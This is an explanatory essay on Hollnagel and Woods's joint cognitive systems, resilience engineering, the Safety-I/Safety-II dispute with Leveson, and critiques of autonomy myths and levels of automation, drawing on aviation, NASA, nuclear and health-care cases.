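# Joint cognitive systems and resilience engineering: Woods and Hollnagel's safety science and its application to AI

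## People and machines as one system

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of work that people and machines do together, such as flying an airliner or running a power station. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, named the field in a 1983 paper. They proposed treating the people and machines that control a task as one system, arguing that analysts who study them separately will miss much of what makes the work succeed or fail. Resilience engineering, the study of how systems adapt to surprise, later grew out of the field, and some professions now apply its ideas to artificial intelligence. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guide from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, applies them to machine learning in control rooms.

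Hollnagel and Woods began working together in 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces the field to problems in the workplaces of the 1970s. Computers had made work more complex, and organisations often installed the new technology badly, which led to failures. Designers meanwhile relied on mostly linear models in which the operator was a fairly simple information processor.

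Unlike neighbouring fields, the new field studied person and machine as a single system. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the founding paper, contrasted their approach with earlier studies of people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. Research on the human-computer interface did deal with thinking, but it treated the person and the computer as separate and tried to improve the exchange between them. Hollnagel and Woods spoke of "co-agency" instead of interaction. In their view, person and machine act together on something else, and the quality of that joint action matters most.

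The difference affects interface design. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's later books, Bade (2008) highlights their criticism of user-friendly menus. They objected that a short menu of clear choices makes work easier only in situations the designer anticipated, and that it stops people from exploring how the system works or finding another way to do the task.

The idea also conflicted with the AI research of the time. In a 2023 panel statement, Woods recalled that AI researchers were trying to solve cognitive work with algorithms alone. He and Hollnagel had already begun to see that such programs were brittle and that their explanations could not keep up with the pace of real operations.

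Hollnagel and Woods gave the fullest statement of the theory two decades later, in two volumes. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), with Hollnagel as principal author, sets out the concepts. The second volume, *Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), led by Woods, works through practical cases and draws general "laws" from them.

### Defining the system by what it does

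*Foundations* first defines a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour in the light of experience to achieve "anti-entropic" ends. Entropy is disorder, so an anti-entropic end is to keep something in order that would otherwise become disordered. Put simply, a cognitive system can control what it does. Organisations, most living organisms and some machines meet this definition.

In *Understanding Cognitive Work*, Sanderson (2017) defines a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with something it works with, which may be another cognitive system, a physical artefact such as a tool, or a social artefact such as a rule. A person with a tool is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together, but one person alone is only a cognitive system.

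A combination of parts counts as a joint cognitive system if it performs in a controlled way, whatever the parts are made of. Control does not have to yield a product; a tightrope walker, for example, is in control but produces nothing. If an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude for an hour and the pilot then holds it by hand, different parts are doing the work but the function is the same, so the analyst still describes the same joint system.

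The boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on its purpose and on the analyst's question. For an airliner on approach, if the question is whether the crew will notice that the autopilot has stopped following the selected heading, the system consists of the two pilots, the autopilot and the instruments. Air traffic control is then part of the environment, as a source of instructions and interruptions. If the question is whether two aircraft will stay safely apart, the system includes the controllers, their radar and both cockpits, because they all help control the distance between the aircraft. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, describes Hollnagel's picture of these nested systems as the skins of an onion, any of which can be the right boundary, depending on the unit of analysis.

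Hollnagel applied the idea in a 2007 article, *Flight decks and free flight*, about plans to give flight crews more freedom to choose their own routes. Most of the concern had been about the effect on pilots in the cockpit. He argued that free flight would move the boundaries of the joint systems and change the demands of control, and that researchers needed to understand those changes before studying pilots' performance.

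Because the definition of a joint cognitive system is flexible, two analysts can draw different boundaries around the system involved in the same accident. The definition provides no basis for calling either boundary wrong, only for judging one more useful for a given purpose. An analyst who draws the boundary tightly around the cockpit will tend to locate the causes of a crash there.

### Control modes and time

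A joint system can have more or less control over its task, and Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model (1993) distinguishes four modes. In *strategic* control, people have ample time, pursue several goals at once and choose actions by predicting how the situation will develop. In *tactical* control, they have enough time to follow plans and known procedures but look less far ahead. In *opportunistic* control, they have only just enough time and choose the next action from habit or from whatever stands out, such as an alarm or a flashing light. In *scrambled* control, they have too little time, focus on a single goal and choose actions almost at random.

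A system moves between the modes mainly because of how much time people believe they have. That belief depends on the time actually available, how fast the process is changing, how competent the people are, and what help they get from their organisation and their displays. People's actions also affect it, which creates a feedback loop. A wrong action in the scrambled mode uses up time and leaves the goal further away, so the pressure rises again. A correct action brings the goal nearer, so people feel that they have more time and regain some control.

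Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran the first independent test of the model in 2001, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*. They asked 24 teams of four to balance supply and demand on a simulated gas network for about an hour. In half of the teams, the members shared a room, and in the other half they worked in separate rooms. Each team saw the network as either a three-dimensional picture or an abstract diagram. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the model's four control modes. The model predicts that teams move through the modes one step at a time, and only five of 280 transitions skipped a step. Teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control, while separated teams with the three-dimensional display spent more time in scrambled control.

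The count of 275 out of 280 is real support, but weaker than it sounds, because someone who rates each minute on an ordered four-step scale will tend to record neighbouring steps whatever the teams are doing. Also, three quarters of the participants were students, who had an hour's training on the task.

In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (March 2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator and treated each crew and its automation as one joint system. In the Boeing 747 scenario, the autopilot stopped following the commanded heading, and then a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two others. Industry experts scored each crew by the share of desirable actions it carried out. One crew acted on the engines at once and turned early towards the runway, which left it too little time. It fell into scrambled control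 and scored 14% for handling the engines. Another crew made time to evaluate before and after each action, stayed between tactical and strategic control, and scored 71%. A third managed its engines opportunistically and scored 29%, but it made time for its second approach and scored 75% on that.

Crews in the higher modes generally scored better. However, Woltjer and colleagues compared only nine crews, picked from near the top and bottom of the experts' scores, and ran no statistical test. The more useful finding is that time pressure depended partly on what the crews themselves did. Good crews freed up time, while at least one poor crew wasted it.

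### The argument against task-allocation lists

If control belongs to the joint system, the usual method of deciding what to automate looks doubtful. Designers divide the work into tasks and give each one to the person or machine that performs it better. The method goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines do well. Fitts was more careful than the designers who turned such comparisons into a procedure. As IFATCA points out, he wanted human operators to have active roles and foresaw that their practical skill would decay otherwise.

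The procedure works only if the tasks are independent of one another. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a 2013 article by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and a colleague, argues that they are not. Automating one task changes the remaining tasks and creates new ones that were not on the original list. A household robot may do much of a chore by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor its progress and step in when it goes wrong. In a larger workplace, people must also coordinate the machine's activity with everyone else's. Woods and his colleagues use the term “substitution myth” for the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work.

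In aviation, for example, Harris notes that two pilots with automation now do the job that once took a crew of four. But the job has changed from flying the aircraft to managing the flight deck, which takes different skills.

Engineers answered the charge of rigidity by letting tasks pass back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that in complex work people and machines often share a function at the same time, so there may be no separate task to hand over.

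A further premise is that people turn any improvement, including the effort that automation saves, into more intense and faster work. *Patterns* calls this the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". Hollnagel (2018), in a set of lecture slides, credits the law to Lawrence Hirschhorn. The history of industrial control rooms fits it well. Stanton and colleagues recount how plants automated parts of their processes, then gathered the controls into one room, then put the information on computer screens. The first two changes let each worker supervise a larger area of plant, and the last cut the number of workers further.

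Taken together, the premises mean that a list of strengths cannot predict whether automation will improve the work, since the list contains neither the new tasks nor the new tempo. Bradshaw and colleagues set the promises of automation against experience in a table of eight rows, which they took from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. Four of the rows, in paraphrase, are these:

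| Promised effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|
| The machine replaces human activity and performance rises. | The whole practice changes: people get new roles and lose familiar habits. |
| The machine takes over work and frees the person. | New mental work appears, often at the wrong times, and people have to do more, faster or in more complex ways. |
| People need less knowledge. | People need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context for a decision because they were out of the loop. |
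| There are fewer human errors. | People and machines both fail, new problems arise in their coordination, and machines can hide information that people need. |

The right-hand column lists troubles for a designer to look for, but not how common or large they are, or whether they outweigh the gains. Sometimes they plainly do not. Woltjer and colleagues acknowledge that highly automated aircraft have brought many safety benefits, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some factory jobs. The argument therefore shows that substitution changes the work, but not that it makes the work worse.

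The law of stretched systems is even less precise. It covers every system but includes no estimate of how much of a gain disappears or how quickly. Sanderson seems right to treat such laws as generalisations from studies in many industries and to advise analysts to be prepared for cases where the expected relationship is absent.

### What the term excludes

One objection to the definition of a joint cognitive system is that it is too broad to explain anything in particular. If a person with a pencil, two people, and one person following a rule all qualify, then almost everything anyone does at work is the activity of a joint cognitive system.

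Strictly, the definition excludes a lone person without tools or rules, and objects that control nothing. In practice, the books narrow the field. In Baxter's summary, cognitive systems engineering concentrates on joint systems with at least one of these features: getting a response from the system takes more than a simple action, and perhaps some planning; the artefact is partly unpredictable to its users, because of ambiguous design or poor training; or the process runs at its own pace, so that time is scarce. An autopilot in bad weather easily meets these conditions, while a pencil normally meets none.

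This answer defends the method more than the concept. The conditions identify when a joint analysis is worth the effort, but the pencil and its user are still a joint cognitive system. The conditions also don't define a fixed class of machines, since a device can be unpredictable to a novice and clear to an expert. Calling something a "joint cognitive system" is best understood as choosing what to study together. That choice is useful when it leads an analyst to something that a study of the parts would miss, such as how the crew created its own shortage of time.

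The idea of treating people and machines as one system has been well received, though not as a novelty. *Design of joint systems*, a paper on the theory of the field, says that the unity of people and technology was "as such not new". Bade admits that he scoffed at Hollnagel's early claim that there is no such thing as "human error", but he later changed his mind completely. He welcomed the breadth of the concept, which let him analyse organisations and machines as wholes, and thought the two volumes were enough to rebuild the theory of library and information science. He is an enthusiast, however, and writes from outside the industries where the theory began. Lundberg and Johansson, who work on automation with changing degrees of autonomy, also accepted the case for studying people and machines together, but found that they needed an additional framework, published in 2021, to describe where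 and when control passes between the two.

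## Resilience engineering and Safety-II

The founders of resilience engineering applied the idea of people and machines as one system to whole organisations, beginning with NASA. Ohio State University's *Woods, David*, a staff biography, dates the start of the work to 2000–2003, as part of the response to several NASA accidents. The best known is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see these strikes as a routine repair problem.

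The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. It listed barriers that stopped people from passing on safety information, an informal chain of command outside the agency's rules, and reliance on past success instead of sound engineering practices such as testing. Woods advised the board on decision-making. He warned in an Ohio State University news release, *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says* (2003), that readers might misinterpret the findings because an outcome looks obvious once it has happened.

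Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the founding book, *Resilience Engineering*, which followed in 2006. Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later became a severe critic of Hollnagel. Woods used the Columbia case to ask what a good safety department would look like. As Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) recount in *Safety II professionals*, he wanted its staff to take part in everyday decisions, know how the work was really going, tell managers about weak points, and have enough independence to challenge those managers.

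### Reliability, robustness and resilience

In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the magazine Increment, Woods distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Reliability is a record of how well a system has performed. Robustness is the ability to keep working, perhaps at a reduced level, under a threat that the designers understand. Resilience is the ability to extend performance when an event goes beyond what anyone planned for.

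A hospital that has gone ten years without losing power has a reliable supply, and one with backup generators is robust against a power cut, but either could still struggle with a disease that the treatment guidelines don't fit. Hospitals faced this problem in early 2020. The guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, and doctors had to learn that this could be an overreaction with COVID-19. Woods credits an informal network of physicians that formed quickly to work out better treatment. He gives the official channel as an example of brittleness, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, sent out new guidance several times a day and hospitals struggled to keep up.

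Woods thinks a good record doesn't reliably predict future performance, because resources are finite and the world changes. Sometimes people simply underestimate how often rare events happen. Hurricane Harvey, for example, caused Houston's third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. Better statistics would help with that. Woods worries more about "model surprise", when an event shows that people's picture of their system, or of the world around it, is wrong. Nobody can rehearse the right response to such an event, but people can practise working together on problems they haven't seen before. He says NASA's Mission Control ran its exercises for this purpose, not to drill a fix for each fault.

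### Graceful extensibility

Woods calls this kind of resilience graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse when events push a system past its limits. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on the theory, explains that in practice, operators facing a completely new failure work out what to do on the spot and change the system so that it functions again.

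The theory starts from the fact that every unit, whether a person, team or department, has a finite capacity to respond. As demand rises, the unit's spare capacity shrinks and it approaches saturation, where it can't respond to anything more. Finding extra capacity takes time, so the unit has to start looking before its spare capacity runs out. Woods told Increment that the idea came from studies of people under heavy workloads, such as anaesthetists, who noticed early signs that overload had become more likely and acted while they still had spare capacity.

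An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. A control-room team can deal with ten alarms an hour. Six arrive in the first hour, and the number rises by one each hour until it reaches twelve in the seventh, where it stays. A colleague from the next control room could raise the team's capacity to thirteen an hour, but needs two hours to arrive and learn the situation.

| When the team asks for help | Alarms in the past hour | Alarms waiting when help takes effect | Time to clear them |
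|---|---|---|---|
| End of hour 3 | 8 | 0 | None |
| End of hour 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 hours |
| End of hour 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 hours |

At the end of hour 3, the team still has a fifth of its capacity free and no proof that it will need help. If the rate had stopped at nine, a colleague borrowed then would have been unnecessary. At the end of hour 7, the need is certain, but the team won't catch up until hour 16. Woods advises acting on early signs, because a problem will have grown by the time the evidence is definitive. That seems right for this team, but it doesn't settle how many unnecessary calls for help are worth making to avoid one late call.

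No unit can keep enough in reserve for every surprise, so Woods argues that neighbouring units must notice when one is close to saturation and be ready to help. He calls this reciprocity. An emergency department, for example, can absorb only a certain number of casualties before it needs staff, space and diagnostic tests from the rest of the hospital.

Suppose the second control room can also handle ten alarms an hour and is receiving six. Lending a colleague cuts its capacity to seven, which is still enough. But if the same disturbance has raised its load to eight, it can't help without falling behind. A neighbour exposed to the same events is therefore an unreliable source of help, even if its staff are willing.

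Spare capacity looks wasteful until it is needed, and Provan and colleagues note that organisations tend to remove it to become more efficient, much as the law of stretched systems would predict. In a set of slides, Woods (2019) says resilience requires preparation, since people can respond to surprise only if someone has already invested in their ability to do so.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel redefined safety because he considered adaptation important. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), defines Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who think this way look for the causes of accidents, then remove them or put up barriers. They tend to see people as a hazard, because people are the most variable part of the system. Safety-II is a system's ability to function as required under varying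 conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are intended and acceptable. On this view, people's variability is a resource.

Safety-II starts from the claim that no procedure can cover every situation in complex work, so people constantly adjust to the time, staff and information they have. An emergency doctor, for example, can't apply every line of a fifty-page guideline to each patient with a headache. These approximate adjustments usually work, but sometimes several combine unexpectedly and cause harm, so success and failure come from the same everyday activity. Failures are also rare. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that studies only its failures ignores the 9,999 successes and misses most of the evidence about how its work gets done.

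Hollnagel and colleagues want safety staff to watch ordinary work and compare "work-as-imagined", the version in the procedures, with "work-as-done". They recommend choosing events to study by frequency rather than severity. They also point out that as an organisation becomes safer, it has fewer accidents to count, so its safety staff find it hard to show that their efforts have worked.

The premise about adjustment is plausible, but a count of events isn't enough to support the conclusion. If most of the 9,999 successes went much the same way, watching fifty of them may teach an observer nearly as much as watching them all. To explain the one failure, an investigator has to compare it with the successes. Failures are also more common than one in 10,000 in the field the white paper addresses. Hollnagel and colleagues put the rate for hospital patients at a few per cent, and up to 10% on some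 counts.

### Leveson's objections and Safety-III

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I a straw man. In forty years of safety engineering, she had not come across an industry that worked that way. In a later paper on health care, *Safety-III*, she points out that hospitals start controlling infection before an outbreak occurs. Engineers also don't usually regard people as a hazard. They keep people in systems because people can deal with the unexpected, and the US aviation regulator has resisted single-pilot airliners for safety reasons.

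Some evidence suggests that Safety-I does describe much of what safety professionals do. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 of them in 12 countries. The tasks that most of them performed included checking compliance, writing procedures, investigating accidents and auditing workers' behaviour. But they also assessed risks in advance, so "reactive" is the wrong word even for them. Leveson separates workplace safety from the safety of engineered products and systems, and accuses Hollnagel of confusing the two. Safety-I looks like a fair, if unflattering, description of much workplace safety, but a poor description of how engineers design aircraft.

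Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Engineers identify the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, and work out how each could arise. They try to eliminate each hazard through design. If they can't, they make it less likely, and as a last resort they limit the harm. In one of Leveson's examples, a nurse can connect a hospital feeding tube to the wrong line if all the connectors fit one another. Policies and training reduce such mistakes, but incompatible connectors prevent them. Safety-III also treats managers, regulators and procedures as controls, and after an accident investigators ask why the whole set of controls failed to prevent it.

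On this basis, she argues that the phrase "things that go right" is too vague for engineering. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while it poisons the neighbourhood. The white paper's definition partly addresses this objection, since a toxic release is not an acceptable outcome. But nobody can decide which outcomes are acceptable without first saying which harms to avoid, so Safety-II still needs hazard analysis.

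Her objection to learning from success is more serious. When people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary, and they may not discover the limit of safe operation until they have crossed it. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. Columbia fits this pattern too, since NASA's managers mostly just counted the safe landings after earlier foam strikes and took them as reassurance. Hollnagel and colleagues do tell their readers to stay alert to possible failure and to guard against optimism. Provan and colleagues go further and have safety staff look for shrinking margins in work that is still succeeding. Learning from success in their sense would have meant asking how close each foam strike had come to disaster.

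One of Leveson's own cases partly supports both sides. A hospital patient was harmed because nobody had given a required drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered, but this operation was new to the hospital and needed it. Nobody had told her this, the usual handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover the drug, and the electronic record didn't show whose job it was. As Safety-II would predict, the harm came from people working as they normally did. But an observer of earlier, successful handovers would have had little reason to ask about a drug that no patient had needed. Investigators found the gap by studying the failure, and only after it had happened three times.

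Leveson's strongest charge is that relying on people to adapt is dangerous. In 2020 Leveson called Safety-II "a giant step backward" that was likely to cause unnecessary accidents. The later paper sets out three conditions, taken from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, that a design must meet before operators can rescue a situation:

- They must be able to tell that something is wrong.
- They must have accurate information about the state of the system, in time to use it.
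- They must have some means of intervening.

In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The operators were well trained and tried to respond, but without power they lost their instruments and their means of control.

### Guided adaptability

Hollnagel and colleagues reply to the general charge by calling Safety-I and Safety-II complementary. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods and reserve Safety-II for the growing number that are not. This position is sensible, but it conflicts with the white paper's claim that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work. The complementary view is more defensible, because incompatible connectors constrain normal work and make it safer. Leveson complained of the same inconsistency in Hollnagel's 2014 book, which in her reading attacks standard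 practices for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them.

Provan and colleagues develop that version under the name "guided adaptability". They contrast this "plan and revise" approach with centralised control, or "plan and conform", in which an organisation decides what is safe and makes everyone follow the plan. Under guided adaptability, people still analyse hazards and write procedures, but they expect the plan to be incomplete and keep checking it against the work. Safety staff spend time with front-line teams, find out where the teams depart from procedure and why, and decide which departures to support and which to stop. They look ahead for trouble, keep spare people and equipment available, and pass information between departments. They also help managers give up some production when safety margins are thin. A company might even celebrate a contract it lost because its bid included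 the cost of safety.

This meets much of Leveson's concern, because someone other than the hard-pressed operator judges whether an improvised practice is safe, and the organisation provides the means to adapt before they are needed. Yet the article is not quite consistent either. It describes guided adaptability as an extension of centralised control, but elsewhere as a "diametrically opposed alternative". The role would also be demanding, since safety staff would have to judge from uncertain signs which departures are dangerous. Provan and colleagues call their account of it tentative.

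### The evidence on outcomes

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) asks whether any of this reduces injuries. Cooper, who works at a safety consultancy, groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View" and finds no published, peer-reviewed study showing that their ideas work in practice. He relies partly on two reviews of resilience engineering. By his account, none of the 472 publications in the first review demonstrated an effect on safety performance. The second covered 46 works on safety management and concluded that there were no quantitative studies of its usefulness.

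The closest thing to a field test in Cooper's article is the use of "positive performance indicators" by Australian construction companies since 1994. These indicators record what managers do to improve safety, not how many people get hurt, and researchers have rarely found reliable links between them and injuries. This suggests that counting good things may be a poor way to measure safety, though the indicators don't measure a team's ability to handle surprise.

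Cooper also compares fishing skippers, who decide alone and keep fishing in worsening conditions, with fleets that have formal safety structures and half the rate of fatal accidents. He presents this as the clearest contrast between the two philosophies. The comparison is a good argument against leaving people to adapt by themselves under commercial pressure, but it has little bearing on guided adaptability, which gives someone the job of telling the skipper to go home.

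Cooper has long published on behaviour-based safety, a rival approach that he praises in the same article, so he is not a neutral judge. But he is right that, as of 2020, supporters of Safety-II were recommending it to companies without outcome studies to back it. The evidence for the conventional approach has gaps too. Provan and colleagues report that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals, who mostly practise centralised control, improve safety in their organisations. Leveson's main evidence is the very low accident rate of commercial aviation, but the industry improved its aircraft, training, regulation and accident reporting over the same decades, so the effect of any one method can't be isolated from that record.

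### How far design can replace improvisation

The main disagreement is over whether designers can control hazards well enough that safety doesn't have to depend on improvisation. Leveson grants that designers can't foresee everything and that operators need the information and controls to deal with the rest. Hollnagel and colleagues grant that well-engineered systems, such as aviation, need little adjustment. They consider health care different because clinicians can seldom cancel or postpone work when conditions are bad. Leveson considers air transport just as complex and adaptive, and therefore takes it as proof that the engineering approach can work in health care too.

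The answer probably depends on the hazard. Designers can remove the danger of a misconnected tube because they can identify it and it has a physical solution, but they could not have removed the early uncertainty about how to treat COVID-19. Even in aviation, how well crews performed in Woltjer and colleagues' simulator study depended partly on how they managed their time.

A control against one hazard can prevent people from dealing with another. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. The captain knew that something was wrong but could do nothing about it, because the door worked as intended. Leveson uses the case to argue that constraining people is sometimes right even though it will occasionally do harm, since attacks from the cabin are the likelier threat. Her argument is persuasive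 for cockpit doors, but it requires the designer to know which threats are likely, and in cases of model surprise the designer is wrong about this.

In principle, investigators could use accident records to find out how much design can do to prevent accidents. They would sort past accidents into those a competent hazard analysis could have predicted at the time and those it could not. This sorting is difficult because, as Woods pointed out about Columbia, almost any hazard looks foreseeable after an accident.

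## Woods on autonomy myths and the laws of robotics

Designers who automate a task build their own model of the world into the machine, and the machine keeps acting on that model even when it is wrong. Woods calls such a machine literal-minded, meaning it cannot tell whether its model matches the world it is in. He takes the idea from a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If someone puts a lamp directly under a thermostat, for example, the thermostat responds correctly to the temperature it measures and switches the heating off, while the rest of the room gets cold.

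In the slides *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) calls the difference between machines and people "Norbert's Contrast". Machines are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. People therefore have to notice when the machine's model no longer fits the world, and correct it. When people fail to do this, developers may answer that the system performed as designed. That can be true without addressing the mismatch, as with the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of false sensor readings.

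The contrast is a little too favorable to people. NASA's managers had a large stake in Columbia's safe return, yet they too misunderstood the foam strikes. Engineers can also give a machine ways to check its model. With a second sensor across the room, the heating system could detect that the two readings disagreed. But such a check catches only the kinds of mismatch that a designer anticipated, so Woods's warning applies best to those nobody foresaw.

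### Doyle's Catch

Developers can easily overlook these mismatches, because they choose the conditions in which they demonstrate a machine. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that with modern simulation and prototyping tools "it is relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions are ideal enough. Woods named this problem Doyle's Catch in a 2016 paper on the risks of autonomy. He added that real conditions are usually far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to work outside the demonstration.

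Alderson and Doyle explain why closing the gap takes so much work. They define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances, so a claim of robustness means little until someone specifies both. A delivery robot's arrival time, for instance, may be robust to crowds but not to snow. Making something work in ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity that robustness requires. Much of the rest goes into control systems that respond to disturbances, and these can fail in new ways. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a software fault crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and had no purpose at that stage of the flight.

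Self-driving cars are an example. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years working on the technology. In about 2014, he took a demonstration ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car, which drove perfectly. He thought the product was very close, but it took many more years. Waymo did eventually start carrying paying passengers without a driver, so Doyle's Catch is a warning about delay and cost, and doesn't imply that a machine will never work outside a demonstration. It also doesn't provide a way to estimate in advance how large the gap between demonstration and product will be.

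### Seven myths

Woods and his colleagues also blame confusion about the word "autonomy". In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on autonomy in military systems. Bradshaw and colleagues built on its findings a year later and described seven myths, which in paraphrase are:

1. Autonomy is a single property.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning new systems.
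3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine doesn't need to work with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Autonomy depends on the fit between a machine, its work and its situation, and treating it as a component hides this. A household thermostat works well by itself in a house, but not outdoors in Antarctica. The same is true of people. A Navy SEAL, a member of an American special forces unit, seems highly autonomous but depends on the rest of the team. Few engineers would claim that a machine can handle every task in every situation, so the argument rules out little, but it is useful for making developers state the conditions they have assumed.

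The fifth myth has a reasonable origin in NASA's Remote Agent software, which was designed for distant spacecraft that could not wait for instructions from Earth in an emergency. Researchers then began to treat complete independence as the goal for machines in general, and the US Navy hoped it would allow smaller crews on large ships. Bradshaw and colleagues ask readers to imagine a coworker who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. Such a person would be a serious nuisance in a fast-moving team. They also point out that the most demanding uses of autonomous machines up to 2013, including military drones and disaster robots, had all involved skilled people in crucial roles.

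The last two myths follow from the substitution myth, which can make full autonomy look like the best choice wherever engineers can achieve it.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Against the first myth, Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to do something unaided. *Self-directedness* is its freedom to act without outside control. Everyday speech uses "autonomous" for both: a person who can live independently is self-sufficient, while an autonomous region is self-directed. A machine can have either property without the other, which leads to different problems:

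| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it can't handle. | The two are in balance, but people may not understand what the machine is doing. |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct most of the work. | Under-reliance: people stop the machine from doing things it can do well. |

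The right balance changes with the situation. If a drone can inspect roofs by itself in calm weather, its owner may reasonably let it fly unsupervised. When the wind rises, the same permission becomes over-trust, even though the drone and its instructions haven't changed.

Bradshaw and colleagues give the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. NASA feared the consequences of a failure, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail and left some of their autonomous abilities unused. This was not obviously a mistake, because the right amount of freedom depends on how serious an error would be as well as on the machine's ability. Suppose a machine gets 99 steps in 100 right, and a person can catch every error by spending an hour on each step. If an error takes 20 hours to repair, unchecked work loses an average of 0.2 hours a step, so checking wastes time. If an error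 takes 1,000 hours to repair, unchecked work loses an average of ten hours a step, so checking is well worth it. The machine is equally self-sufficient in both cases. Bradshaw and colleagues mention the consequences of failure, but their diagram doesn't include them.

### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Most engineers learned to think of autonomy as a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the original scale in 1978, ranging from full human control to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Its best-known descendant is the six-level scale for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

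The Defense Science Board's task force told the Department of Defense to stop debating the definitions of levels, which it had found irrelevant to both successes and failures. A mission consists of many functions, often simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels equate very different kinds of work, leave out teamwork and give designers little guidance. The order of the levels is also unclear. If one pilot uses the autopilot but sets the engine thrust by hand, and another does the reverse, neither aircraft is plainly at the higher level. Sheridan has agreed with part of the criticism. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as writing in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

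Levels of automation also have defenders. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, reviews a 2018 special issue of a journal that debated them. In that issue, Mica Endsley, who had published a scale with Kaber in 1999, argued that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model, and hers treats the level as one variable alongside others such as the interface. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, proposes both simplifying and elaborating a related model to make it more useful to designers.

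One reason to keep some kind of scale is that important claims about automation depend on it. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Testing this claim requires a way to tell which of two designs has more automation.

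In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning respond to Kaber, who by their account defended levels of automation as useful, pointed to SAE's adoption of them, and thought researchers should not discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one.

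Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that the degree of automation predicts people's performance. Only four of the experiments used participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one of those four, better in another, and no different in the other two. Their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, found no effect of automation on performance or workload. The operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, contrary to what the conundrum would suggest.

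Five experiments are too few to show that levels of automation never predict anything in complex work, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may have predictive value for simple tasks. But the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to use them in a power station. Experience in aviation is also discouraging. Several airlines based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels, then revised them to let pilots choose whatever combination of automatic features suited the situation.

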